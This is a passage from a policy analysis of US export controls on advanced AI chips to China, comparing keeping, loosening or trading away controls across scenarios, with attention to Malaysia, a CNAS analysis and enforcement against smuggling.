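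The evidence that controls helped China's chip industry is more indirect. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports research that reached this conclusion. By August, Chinese chips dominated the home market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). China had wanted better chips of its own since at least 2017, so the controls cannot be the only cause. But they gave Chinese companies that might have stayed with Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei, which then had more money to spend on improving its chips.

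Both claims can be true because they concern different periods. China can have fewer chips this decade and a more independent industry in the next. Chinese analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) expect much the same. They predict that tighter controls will limit computing power, while demand for cheap AI services will speed up the move to Chinese chips.

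Supporters of loosening export controls say that China will stay dependent on American chips if it can buy them. The H200 sales came closest to testing this, and the result was discouraging because Beijing limited imports. But it was not a fair test, since the H200 was an ageing chip that carried a 25% tariff, and Beijing had seen Washington cut off supplies before. Loosening the controls in 2026 may therefore not restore the dependence that might have lasted if Washington had never imposed them.

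### The choice as a race, and as several contests

In a two-country race, the decisive factor is each side's computing power, and American chips could quickly change China's share. Suppose Nvidia produces 100 units of computing power a year and Huawei produces 4. If Nvidia sold a tenth of its output to China, China's new supply would rise from 4 units to 14, while everyone else's would fall only from 100 to 90. Anyone who thinks the race will end by 2030 should therefore want tight controls. John Moolenaar draws the same conclusion, and is quoted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as saying that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

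The view that AI is a two-country race can also support loosening export controls on chips, if the race lasts well past 2027. By 2040, a Chinese chip industry that had grown up without American competition might matter more than a Chinese chip shortage in 2027. So people who share this view can disagree about the controls, depending on when they expect the race to end.

Treating AI as several contests makes the policy more selective. Controls are most clearly useful in the contest to build the best model, where large clusters of chips matter most. An army that wants to run an existing model needs far fewer chips, and smugglers could supply them. The contest over sales depends on whether Chinese customers would still buy American chips, which looks doubtful after the H200 episode. The customers who matter most in the contest over standards are in countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, which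 might choose Chinese technology if American chips become too hard to get.

This view favours blocking large-scale training while allowing ordinary commercial uses. The November rule already does some of this through its size threshold and its exemption for recommendation systems.

### The choice as a shared safety problem

For someone mainly worried about losing control of AI, the decision depends on whether China would accept checks and what American companies would do with a longer lead. Tight controls could make AI safer if the companies used the extra months to slow down and test their models. If they kept going at full speed, the controls would only make an accident more likely to begin in the United States than in China.

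RAND's model of the race suggests that countries will keep having reasons to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate. A trade could provide one, but selling chips is a poor way to do it, because the United States cannot take them back if China breaks the agreement. Renting out computing power is better, since the owner can switch it off. A trade might work like this:

1. China declares its largest AI data centres and lets inspectors count the chips and measure the electricity use.
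2. Washington licenses Chinese companies to rent a fixed amount of computing power in a third country, for training runs below an agreed limit.
3. The host country and both governments check that the companies keep to the limit.
4. If the checks succeed for six months, the amount increases. If China blocks an inspection, access ends the same day.

The United States would not need a new law to begin, because the November rule lets officials approve licences case by case.

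China may not want this trade. Its leaders have left American chips in a warehouse, so they evidently care more about independence than about having more H200s. Access to newer chips would be a better offer but a bigger risk for the United States. If China refused every version of the offer, the United States could not use the controls to bargain, although they would still slow China down.

### What does Malaysia want?

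In an analysis of only the United States and China, Malaysia appears mainly as a loophole in export controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

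A Malaysian minister's decision depends on how many local data centres rely on Chinese customers, whether Malaysian companies can still buy chips, and what happens if the government fails to stop smuggling. The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. Threatening to buy from Huawei instead would not help Malaysia much yet, since Huawei cannot meet demand even in China.

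Looser controls would suit Malaysia best commercially and tight controls worst. A trade could also be attractive if Malaysia hosted the data centres where Chinese companies rented computing power under inspection. Malaysia would then earn money from both sides, but it would also be the first place either side blamed for cheating.

This view matters to Washington too, because American officials cannot watch every data centre in Johor and rely partly on Malaysian customs officers and regulators to enforce the controls. Malaysian officials have more reason to help if their country's companies can get chips in return for checking who uses them. An analyst who considered only the United States and China would treat the five countries' irritation as a diplomatic problem and miss its effect on whether the controls work.

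### Which option survives in all four worlds?

The table rates the three options in each of the four worlds from the earlier scenario set, based on their effect on American security and on the risk of a shared disaster. The ratings come from the author's reasoning, not from a model or an exercise.

| World | Keep tight controls | Loosen them | Offer a trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected leader (lead lasts, agreements verifiable) | Tolerable: protects the lead but wins no limits | Poor: gives away part of the lead for nothing | Good: obtains limits while the United States can still refuse |
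| Fortress (lead lasts, agreements not verifiable) | Tolerable: slows a rival that nobody can check, but may provoke it | Bad: could supply a secret project | Tolerable: no deal is possible, so the controls stay |
| Shared limits (lead quickly copied, agreements verifiable) | Poor: a cap would leave China short of chips, so it refuses | Tolerable: loses little lead and makes a cap fairer | Good: gives China a reason to accept a cap |
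| Free-for-all (lead quickly copied, agreements not verifiable) | Tolerable: limits how much AI China can run, not what it can copy | Tolerable: earns sales but lets China run more AI | Tolerable: no deal is possible, so the controls stay |

The trade is the only option that does at least tolerably in every world. This is partly because of how it is designed, since the government keeps its controls if the conditional offer fails. That advantage would disappear if American officials wanted a deal so badly that they accepted inspections that did not work. In the fortress world, they would then have supplied a secret project while believing they had prevented one. A government that does not trust itself to walk away should keep tight controls, which do badly only in the shared-limits world.

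The ratings also depend on enforcement. If smugglers can bring in another million chips, tight controls and the offer to relax them are both worth less in every row.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* similarly compares American outcomes under a transactional approach to China and under robust enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either. A middle path could be worse than both if the rules kept changing. Beijing would have little reason to make concessions for a supply it couldn't rely on, and Chinese companies would stock up whenever Washington relaxed the rules.

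The table gives more reason to doubt the January decision than the November one. In January the United States eased the rules on H200s, and the published conditions protected American customers and security but required nothing of China on AI safety. An official who had considered the shared-limits world would at least have asked what China might give in return.

Washington can also prepare for the possibility that China gets ahead anyway. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, much as nuclear powers became less nervous once their weapons could survive a first strike. Backup data centres and better-protected networks would be useful in all four worlds, under any chip rules.

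### How does this compare with the CNAS analysis?

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) varies who has AGI instead of how long a lead lasts. It considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, one has it, and both have it. It also describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and effects on politics.

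CNAS's phases add timing, which the four worlds lack. While both countries are pursuing AGI, chips affect how fast each can do research, and both could gain from a trade. Once one country is about to succeed, it has much less reason to bargain, and a sudden tightening of controls might look to the other like preparation for an attack. If only one country has AGI, chips limit how many copies it can run, and a rival that steals the model will need chips to use it. A trade on chips is therefore most likely to succeed in the first phase. Waiting for a clear sign that this phase is ending would be risky because, as CNAS warns, the phases may blur together if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives.

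CNAS advises policymakers to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination instead of choosing "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation". Its nine recommendations lean towards rivalry. It wants diplomatic channels on AI with China as well as allies. But it also wants to keep American resources and technology from helping Chinese AI, to rehearse how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. On chips, this is close to keeping tight controls while talking to China. The trade would go against the advice to keep American technology from helping Chinese AI, at least in part.

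The difference comes mostly from assumptions about verification. A trade looks attractive in the table because inspections work in two of the four worlds. Somebody who thinks working inspections are unlikely within the next few years should give those worlds little weight, which leads to a position close to CNAS's. So a wide analysis does not have to favour cooperation. CNAS considered loss of control, domestic politics and several possible futures, and still recommended a mostly competitive policy.

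### Can a government afford to look this widely?

Wider analysis takes time, and AI companies will not wait for it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A rule on renting took another 18 months, during which Chinese companies could keep using data centres abroad. An official who wanted to close only that gap might have done so sooner.

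Other countries' objections helped to defeat the plan, which is also a reason to consult them earlier. Narrow measures can be slow too. A bill to cover remote access has passed the House of Representatives but is not yet law. A government can limit the delay by leaving existing controls in force while it studies the alternatives, and by setting a date for the decision. It should spend more time on steps it cannot reverse, such as selling chips, than on those it can, such as granting a six-month rental licence.

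A second objection is that when a decision serves many goals, nobody is clearly responsible for it. The chip rules already have this problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen anyone else write one of the bureau's rules.

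The Treasury secretary, Bessent, speaks for the United States on both the AI dialogue and the trade truce. This could help in striking a bargain, because officials in one department would know both what they were offering and what they wanted. But if the Treasury relaxes a control next spring, outsiders will not know whether the reason was safety, security or tariffs. It would help to name one official to make the decision and to publish the fact that decided it. For example, the official might write that the licence depends on inspectors having counted the chips at every declared site. If the count later proved wrong, Congress could question that official about it.

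The most serious objection is that a rival could keep racing. China could negotiate for a year, use the rented computing power, improve Huawei's chips and then withdraw. Staged access limits the damage, since China would get little before its first inspection and could lose the rest at once, but it would still keep any model it had trained and any time it had gained. Talks could also weaken the controls before anyone signs an agreement, because Malaysia has less reason to offend Chinese customers by enforcing a rule that may soon disappear. If automated research makes a six-month lead decisive, these losses could be too large to risk, and the United States should insist on inspections before offering any access.

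Refusing to negotiate also has drawbacks. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the November rule by warning of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new chip curbs among the possible strains on relations after the Shenzhen summit. An analysis that considers only who has more chips would leave out what China might do in return.

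### Decisions that stay the same

Sometimes a wider analysis supports the same decision. Enforcing the rules against chip smuggling makes sense on every view. A country that wants to win the race needs enforcement to protect its lead. One that wants an agreement needs it too, because inspectors cannot verify a limit if a million chips are unaccounted for. Even a government that loosened the rules for most customers would want to keep chips from criminals and the Chinese armed forces. Protecting American models from theft also makes sense on every view, because a stolen model harms the leader in a race and could put a dangerous system in the hands of people with no safeguards.

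The decision on H200s may also matter less than either side of the American debate assumes. As long as Beijing keeps most of the chips out, China will receive few whether or not Washington permits the sales. An official with limited time for chip policy would do better to work on smuggling, or on the terms for Malaysia, than on another scenario about the H200.
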